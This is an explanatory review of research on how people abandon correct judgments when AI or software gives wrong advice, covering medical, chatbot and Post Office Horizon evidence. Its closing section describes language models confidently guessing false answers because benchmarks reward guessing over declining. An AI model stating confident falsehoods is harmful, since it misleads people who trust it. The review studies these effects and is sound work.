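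Four papers in her review recorded clinicians' decisions before and after the advice. The clinicians switched from a correct decision to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Because they had a correct answer and gave it up, this is better evidence than anything from the calculator or cockpit experiments. But the rate can't be compared directly with the 42% in the bathtub study, because it also depends on how often the software was wrong, which very few of the healthcare studies reported.

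According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, the published version of the review covered 74 papers and described automation bias as "a fairly robust and generic effect" across fields. Goddard was more cautious in the thesis, finding that few studies had set out to measure the effect and that many of the figures came from experiments designed for other purposes.

Goddard then ran her own experiment, in which 26 British general practitioners each worked through 20 prescribing scenarios. For each one, they decided what to prescribe, saw advice from a simulated system that was right 70% of the time, and decided again. Their initial answers were right about half the time. They switched more often when they had been less confident beforehand. Doctors who trusted the simulator more also switched more often, as did those with fewer years of experience. When doctors switched,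 their confidence went up, as it did among the students who talked to GPT-4.5. The results don't suggest that changing their minds left these doctors doubting themselves, although Goddard asked only about confidence in each decision and had few volunteers.

Prescribing software more often raises alerts. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees each entered prescriptions for nine imaginary patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. For three patients the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug, for three it missed it and raised a false alert about a safe drug, and for three there was no checking software. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and gave them a standard drug reference inside the program.

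| Software | Dangerous drug missed | Safe drug withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49% | 7% |
| Correct alerts | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong alerts | 78% | 64% |

The software was very useful when it worked. When it failed, students missed many dangers that they would probably have caught without it. Without an alert, those students never looked closely enough to form a correct belief about the dangerous drug, so they had not given one up.

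The withheld drugs are harder to interpret. An alert appeared only after the student had entered the prescription, so a student who withheld a safe drug was removing something she had just entered. She was copying from a list, though, so she needn't have believed the drug was safe when she entered it. She could also have thought that leaving out a drug was the cautious choice. The alerts changed what students did, since few of them withheld the same kind of drug without one, but the researchers didn't record what the students had believed beforehand.

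Longer patient histories and interruptions made no detectable difference to these errors. Students have little experience of prescribing, but *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

### The Post Office Horizon case

Unlike the participants in these experiments, Britain's sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran post office branches, faced lasting consequences from a computer system's errors. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Because of bugs, it sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for these shortfalls. Many paid from their own savings, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. In 2019 the High Court found that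 the early version of the system was "not remotely robust", and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of the convictions.

Some former sub-postmasters told Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry that they had come to think the mistakes were their own. The Post Office's helpline had often told them that nobody else was having trouble. This is much closer to a loss of self-trust than anything in the experiments. They doubted their competence at work they had done for years, and the doubt could last for months because each new set of accounts seemed to confirm it. Their experience also fits the earlier arithmetic, in which someone who overrates a machine's accuracy and keeps disagreeing with it will underrate her own.

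But the Post Office also pressed sub-postmasters to accept the software's figures. It insisted that the figures were right, demanded money and threatened prosecution. It also told people falsely that nobody else had problems, which removed the best evidence that the system was at fault. Chatbot users very rarely face that kind of pressure. Paying a shortfall or pleading guilty to false accounting also doesn't show that a person believed the figures, because some people did so to avoid prison or keep their branch. Others continued, correctly, to blame the software. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, called the helpline 91 times and defended himself in the High Court, where he lost and faced costs of about £321,000 that bankrupted him.

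The law made it harder for sub-postmasters to be believed. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters could rarely produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

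The presumption can mislead courts even though most computers work correctly most of the time, because the computer records that courts see aren't a random sample. If a system gets 99.9% of monthly accounts right across 10,000 branches, it still produces ten false accounts every month, and those are the ones that an honest sub-postmaster will dispute. To decide who is right, a court would need to compare the number of false shortfalls with the number of real thefts, which it can't do from the system's overall reliability alone.

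## How often do people follow a chatbot that is wrong?

In experiments published in 2026, people who got a wrong answer from a chatbot followed it from about 20% to more than 90% of the time. Much of this variation comes from whether the researchers counted everyone who ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer or only people who had first given the right one. The experiments also differed in their conditions, especially in whether participants learned that the chatbot had been wrong before. None of them tested professionals on questions from their own work.

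### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. The paper contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator. The distinction isn't very sharp, because the students who copied wrong results from LaCour's faulty calculator also seem to have surrendered.

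Participants in all three experiments answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The correct answer is 5 cents.

Some participants could open a chat window and ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for help as often as they liked, or not at all. Hidden instructions made the model give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

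Study 1 tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those without a chatbot got 46% of the questions right. Those with one got 71% right when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. People with a chatbot opened it on only about half of the questions. When they opened it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

Four in five is too high an estimate of how many people abandoned their own judgment, because many of them would have given the tempting wrong answer without any help. The fall in accuracy is a better guide to the harm. Accuracy fell 14 points across all the questions with a wrong chatbot, or about 27 points on the 53% where people opened the chat, if the whole fall came from those. So of every 80 wrong answers that people took from the chatbot, perhaps 27 replaced a right answer and the rest replaced a wrong one. This is only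 a rough estimate, because participants didn't give their own answers first.

By the same figures, if people had behaved in the same way, a chatbot that was right more than 36% of the time would have raised their average score.

Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it. Accuracy rose less, from 46% to about 51%, since the chatbot was right half the time. So people with the chatbot were more overconfident. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident than the others.

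In Study 2, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On a question without the chatbot, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 47% for those with no limit. But they weren't noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice, which they did 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that people under time pressure were more likely to follow a wrong answer than to reject it and find the right one. That estimate is very imprecise, and part of the reason may be that people in a hurry often rejected the chatbot's answer and then gave a different wrong one.

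A correct chatbot especially helped people in a hurry. Those who opened the chat at least twice got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and 12% when it was wrong.

In Study 3, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after every question whether their answer was correct. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other half. They were also slightly more likely to accept correct advice, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than just more suspicious of all advice.

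This improvement is real but smaller than it looks, because the money and feedback also made people better at answering alone, raising their accuracy on a question without the chatbot from 42% to 64%. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 46% right, about 19 points below their accuracy without it. For people with no money or feedback, the gap was about 12 points. Each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the comparison is imprecise, but there is no sign in it that wrong advice became less harmful. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people got both.

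The press has quoted two figures for these experiments. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time, the figure from Study 1. The other common figure, 73%, pools all three experiments, including the people who had money at stake and got feedback. In the pooled data, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 20% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7%. Both figures include only questions on which people opened the chat.

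"Surrender" describes a state of mind, but the experiments recorded only what people did. A participant who worked through the bat problem, got 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered, even though the mistake was her own. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, which fits the researchers' account but doesn't show how carefully anyone checked. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were "a clean demonstration" of the effect, not a complete map of how people use AI (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*).

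### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The puzzles in those experiments had no "I don't know" option, though that is the best answer to many questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, that tested whether people still suspend judgment (decline to answer because they don't know enough) when AI advice is available.

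Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would tend to make up an answer. One question was what pet a character has in the animated film *Joseph: King of Dreams*. She has a cat, but the model suggested a monkey, a falcon or a dove. Participants could decline to answer any question, and the researchers counted "I don't know", blanks and random typing as declining.

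In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model each question, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. Studies 1b, 2 and 3 avoided this problem by showing people who asked for advice one of three answers saved from Study 1a. In Study 4, the saved answers appeared automatically, much like the AI summaries above search results. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining.

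Each pair of figures below gives the result without AI, then with it. Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers reported accuracy only for Studies 2 to 4.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% → 6% | | |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% → 3% | | |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 30 → 76 |
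| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 38 → 74 |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | |

News reports have mixed results from different studies. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, pairs a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% with a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9%. The first comes from Study 1b. The second is the average for people with no money at stake in Studies 2 to 4, who declined to answer less often even without AI. The claim about confidence comes only from Study 2, where people without AI declined least often. The researchers suspect that asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess, so they dropped the question from Study 3.

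People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right. In Study 3, people with no AI and no money at stake got about 28 of every 100 questions right, got 40 wrong and declined 32. Those with AI got about 11 right and 88 wrong. About 30 of the extra wrong answers replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a correct answer. So, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out, the advice must have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. It isn't clear whether those people already had the right answer in mind or would have remembered it if the AI hadn't answered first.

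Some of the correct answers in the AI groups may have been copied from the AI. The saved suggestions included that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green and that the *Bend It Like Beckham* team wears white with blue trim. The researchers' marking key accepts "green" and "white" for these questions. Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored about 6% on average, or 11% if both answers counted. With no money at stake, the AI groups scored between 7% and 11%, so overall they did no better than someone who copied everything.

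Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people more willing to say "I don't know", and that this effect would be smaller when AI advice was available. The second part failed in all three studies that tested it. In Study 2, money had no significant effect on how often people declined to answer. The researchers thought people might have forgotten about the money, so in Study 3 they put a reminder next to every question. Declining then rose by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, a difference well within what chance could produce. In Study 4, it rose by about 5 points without AI and 6 points with it, and only the rise with AI was statistically significant.

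Having money at stake made people less reliant on the AI. In Study 3, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others, and they got more questions right but still did badly. At the rates in that study, a person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with AI advice and about 3 cents without it.

The researchers argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Under these payment rules, it makes sense to answer whenever you think you are more likely to be right than wrong, so someone who believes AI is usually right about films should answer.

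Those reasons may have been quite good. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered most of them correctly. All three failed on the question about the car Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A participant used to these models would have had no particular reason to expect invented answers about the other films. The experiments show how badly people can do when an AI system is much less reliable than they assume and they get no warning, but not how often that happens.

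### Answers that people had already given

Neither group of researchers recorded what people thought before they saw the advice. An earlier experiment did, using a talking robot instead of a chatbot. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played drone operators. They watched eight images flash past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, and then had to remember how one had been marked. After they answered, the robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they answered again.

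When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. These figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and about 72% of their incorrect ones. So they showed some discernment, but because they had usually been right, they lost far more correct answers than they gained. Most of the answers they reversed were not firmly held, though. People who reversed had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, and their confidence afterwards was almost the same.

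Jones and colleagues used a similar sequence with real conversations, and in one experiment they chose answers that people felt sure about. In each of their four experiments, participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's initial answer.

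The bathtub question came from the pool used in Experiment 3, with 420 students. The fifth conversation was always about a question that the student had got right, with an average confidence of 95%, so the advisor was always wrong. Some students had an advisor that had been right in all four earlier conversations, and the rest had one that had been wrong in all four. Half of the students got correctness feedback after each conversation. Among those who talked with the advisor, the shares who switched to the wrong answer were:

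| Advisor's record | With correctness feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

The 67% are people who gave up a correct answer because an advisor with a perfect record told them something false. The researchers' summary describes the figures as how often people trusted "helpful" and "unhelpful" models, which could suggest that 67% accepted good advice. Feedback made people less likely to follow an advisor that had always been wrong, but more likely to follow the first error of one that had always been right.

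The earlier conversations with a helpful advisor also showed students that their confidence could be misplaced. The researchers had picked two questions for those conversations that the student had confidently got wrong, so she twice disagreed with the advisor and learned that it was right. When they disagreed a third time, she had some reason to give way, even though she happened to be right.

Without feedback, the students didn't distinguish between the two advisors. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Nearly half of the students whose advisor had argued for four falsehoods in a row still let it talk them out of a correct answer. They had often resisted its earlier false arguments, but this didn't seem to make them warier of it.

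The 21% figure is also uncertain because the group had only about fifty students. About 3% of people this confident would be expected to switch by chance, and the difference between 3% and 21% was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

High initial confidence gave people some protection. In the last conversation of Experiment 2, which gave no feedback, students discussed one of the questions they had been least sure of, and the advisor persuaded them 89% of the time. In the comparable groups of Experiment 3, where students had been almost certain of their answers, it persuaded them 44% of the time. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a chatbot arguing for a false answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% sure of the right one, and still persuade 60% of people who were 90% sure. Confidence made less difference when people started with a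 wrong answer and the chatbot argued for the right one, with estimates of 83% and 77%.

Distrusting the advisor didn't reliably stop students from following it either. In Experiment 1, students got feedback, and their last conversation was about a question they had been unsure of. Those whose advisor had been wrong four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its answer in that conversation. That answer was correct for about half of them, so 61% isn't the rate at which they switched to a wrong answer.

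A chatbot's arguments were much more persuasive than its answer alone. In Experiment 3, 42% of students who had a conversation switched answers, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. The figure for conversations would probably have been higher if GPT-4.5 had always followed its instructions. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half of its tenth-day size. The correct answer is day nine, but when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations.

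Experiment 4 compared human advisors with GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, and gave all participants feedback. People ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and a human advisor's answer 65% of the time, but these figures include conversations in which the advisor defended the answer the person already had. A fairer comparison uses only participants' last conversations in which the advisor argued for a falsehood. People ended up with the false answer in 63% of these conversations with the chatbot and 33% of those with humans.

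The human advisors were other participants, though. They had to argue for the side the researchers assigned them, whatever they believed, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. The experiment shows that a chatbot is more persuasive than a stranger with no special knowledge of the subject, but it didn't compare the chatbot with someone who knows the subject well, such as a physics teacher.

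A good record also helped the chatbot more than it helped human advisors. In the last conversation, the chatbot won 90% of the time if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that advisors who didn't understand a correct answer may have explained it badly, and so got little credit for being right.

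### Putting the results on one scale

The rates at which people followed wrong advice aren't comparable across these experiments, but we can estimate the share of correct answers people lost because of it. Where the researchers recorded initial answers, this is the share of correct ones that people changed. Otherwise, it is the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy of people without AI. For example, accuracy in Study 4 of Marcoccia and colleagues fell from 27.1% to 7.2% when no money was at stake, a loss of about 73% of the correct answers.

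| Experiment | Correct answers lost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | about 31% | Comparison with people without AI |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4, no money at stake | about 73% | Comparison with people without AI |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4, money at stake | about 47% | Comparison with people without AI |
| Holbrook and colleagues, Experiment 1 | about 53% | Initial answers |
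| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 3, conversations | 42% | Initial answers |

The figure for Shaw and Nave is low partly because people never opened the chat on about half of the questions. If the whole loss came from the questions where they opened it, the loss would be about 59% of the correct answers on those questions.

The comparisons with people who had no AI are good evidence that wrong advice made people answer correctly less often, because the researchers assigned participants to groups at random. But only the experiments that recorded initial answers show individuals changing a correct answer. In the drone experiment, many of the initial answers were little better than hunches. Experiment 3 of Jones and colleagues is the strongest evidence that people abandon correct beliefs, since the students had answered correctly and said they were almost certain.

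That experiment is also the furthest from ordinary use, because the chatbot had instructions to mislead people. The film experiments used mistakes that a model had made by itself, but participants didn't give their own answers first. A realistic estimate would require recording what people believed before an ordinary chatbot made its own mistakes, and none of these experiments did that.

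## Does expertise protect people from wrong AI advice?

A specialist answering questions in her own field should be harder to mislead than the people in those experiments, because she is more likely to be right when her answer differs from the AI's. She may also know which of her answers are less reliable and which kinds of cases the AI often gets wrong. Nearly all the evidence comes from medicine, and it suggests that experience reduces the harm from wrong advice but doesn't eliminate it.

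### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which was in fact simulated. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

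| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Their experience made almost no difference to their scores when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, they did much better than the other readers but still misgraded more than half of the mammograms. The radiologists didn't simply copy the AI, since that would have given them scores of 100% when it was right and 0% when it was wrong.

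The gap between the two columns is larger than the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If the very experienced group would have got, say, 65% right alone, then about 20 points of the gap came from wrong suggestions lowering their score, and the other 17 came from correct suggestions raising it.

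*Augmentation or erosion* adds that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient depended on the readings. But radiologists might trust a more accurate system more, just as the students in the bathtub study put more trust in an advisor that had always been right.

The same review describes a small eye-tracking experiment that did include unaided reading. Ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers found a median of 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. However, the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI mistakes.

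### Doctors with training in AI

Knowing about AI's weaknesses might help more than knowing medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

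Three reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of differences that fit the data) from 8.3 to 19.7. For the leading diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

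Those averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the doctors lost nothing on those three, they lost about 28 points on each of the others. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted GPT-4o, so some doctors probably never saw the errors.

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show that it was useless. Untrained doctors might have done worse. But a course like this would still leave doctors exposed, because a doctor who has learned that GPT-4o makes mistakes must still work out the diagnosis herself to find out whether it has made one about her patient. Doctors in the trial had about 12 minutes for each case.

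She also had good reason to follow the model most of the time. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial in Pakistan, in which 58 trained doctors scored 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. By the earlier formula, a doctor who knew those figures should usually defer to the model when they disagreed. Even the doctors who were shown planted errors in the first trial scored far higher than 42.6%, though the two trials may have used different cases.

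### Recording professionals' answers before and after

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recorded what participants thought before they saw the AI's advice, which neither Dratsch nor Qazi did. The participants, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, looked for injuries in X-rays of arms and hands. They judged each image first without AI, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its verdict with a percentage for its confidence. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations, and it classified one abnormal examination as normal with 99.3% confidence.

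Students reported changing their minds after 32.7% of the AI's verdicts, and qualified radiographers after 19.3%. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, a net loss of about 16% of their correct answers. Radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.3%, a net loss of about 6%. When the AI was right, radiographers gained slightly more than students did, 14.7 points against 13.0. The radiographers changed their minds less often and seem to have chosen better when to do it.

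This is encouraging, but the measurements are rough. The initial answers were about single images and the final ones about whole examinations, so some of the change may have come from seeing more of the patient's X-rays. Many participants used a phone, and each saw only three examinations. The change in accuracy was statistically significant when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) show individual decisions more clearly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built an assistant, CORA, that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question from what it finds, and displays the passages as citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether each passage supported it, and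 answered again.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with gains at every level of experience. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the right answer. Nobody had instructed CORA to mislead anyone, so this is closer to ordinary use than the bathtub conversations.

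CORA's answers came from Llama 4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers but is weaker than the leading models. With GPT-5 instead, CORA got 93% of the larger question set right. A stronger model would have given these physicians fewer wrong answers, but the experiment can't show whether they would have been any better at resisting the remaining ones.

### When experts reject good advice

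The physicians in Chanda's study more often made the opposite mistake, failing to adopt correct advice. On 171 occasions the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and on 61 of those the physician didn't adopt CORA's answer. Someone who accepted every CORA suggestion would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians did.

Senior doctors may be especially prone to being misled by wrong AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnosed 100 images, then diagnosed them again three months later with the help of an AI that diagnosed 95% of them correctly.

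| Doctors | Correct alone | Correct with AI | Followed the AI when it contradicted them | Correct when they rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 66% | 42% |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84% | 47% |
| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 80% | 17% |

The professors did much better than the senior residents before seeing the AI's advice but worse afterward, partly because they rejected more of it, usually wrongly. They were still right far more often than the junior residents when they overruled the AI. But when the AI is this accurate, even a professor needs an unusually good reason to reject its advice.

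Three professors are too few to represent their profession. Some of their apparent mistakes may also have been reasonable disagreements with the two ear specialists who labelled the test images. The same specialists had labelled the images used to train the AI, so it had in effect learned to match the judgments it was tested against. The three-month gap also makes it harder to attribute changed diagnoses to the AI. Doctors went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one 46 times, but in 33 of those cases the AI agreed with their original diagnosis, so its advice can't have persuaded them to change it.

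Küper and colleagues (2025) report a much larger experiment, with 223 dermatologists, in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 63% to 65% after they saw an AI's advice. They relied mainly on their own judgment, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 7 points, while right advice raised it by 3. Early-career and established dermatologists did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

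Doctors have also gained little from access to a language model that outperformed them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some physicians had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test this. Medical Economics, reporting on an August 2026 article in JAMA, describes a wider tendency, strongest among highly trained experts, for people to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate.

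AI can still help experts overall. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients with AI, compared with 40.4% without it. In both settings, the AI marks a place the doctor can inspect, which is much easier than checking a diagnosis made from a long case history.

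### Skill, confidence and knowing where the AI fails

Years in a profession are only a rough guide to skill at a particular task. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. When the tool was wrong, only 10% correctly rejected its diagnosis, and those who knew more dermatology did better. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, cites two studies in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. The skill that protects someone is therefore quite narrow, and a doctor who is excellent at treating diabetes may know too little about moles to reject an AI tool's wrong diagnosis of one.

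Confidence in that skill protects people less reliably. The same review cites a study in which people with higher self-confidence were less susceptible to wrong advice, but a confident person will also keep a wrong answer when the machine is right. Confidence after taking advice isn't much of a guide either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software's suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel surer when the software was on, but their confidence didn't match the software's accuracy.

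Knowing when this particular system is likely to be wrong would help most. The citations gave Chanda's physicians some evidence about that. They kept their own right answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer that it doesn't establish. But physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so being persuaded by it may also have made them more likely to see support.

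Case-by-case warnings are another source of such knowledge. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a package that included these warnings raised the scores of doctors with AI training who were using ChatGPT-5.1.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found little sign that doctors learn a system's weak points by using it. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive. In both groups, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were meaningless. The physicians saw each patient's outcome straight away, yet they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest, when the right answer was 50 for both.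 In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, but these physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest.

It was reasonable for the physicians to trust the labels at first, since they knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was faulty. But following the labels also hid the evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients. That left only about three out of thirty untreated, too few to tell much about how the group would have done without the drug.

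## Why does a confident wrong answer displace a correct belief?

The physicians who trusted those drug labels knew nothing about the disease, so they had no belief to give up. It is harder to explain why someone who already has the right answer lets a chatbot replace it. For that to happen, the chatbot has to state a wrong answer firmly, and the person has to treat that answer as better evidence than whatever she had in mind.

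### Why language models guess

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every document were accurate. A model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so if someone's birthday appears in the documents only once or never, the model has almost no basis for predicting it. The model can still produce a sentence with a plausible date, and researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

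Kalai and colleagues turn this into mathematics by imagining that someone uses the model to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that, roughly:

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

A model will produce false statements wherever valid and invalid ones are hard to tell apart. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training documents. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to a model that has only been pretrained, because later training can teach it to answer "I don't know".

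*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model that declines fails to supply the truth but doesn't tell anyone a falsehood.

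Declining costs a model points, though. Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine out of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and an honest refusal has none. OpenAI gives figures for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions:

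| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini wins, although about three quarters of what it tells people is false.

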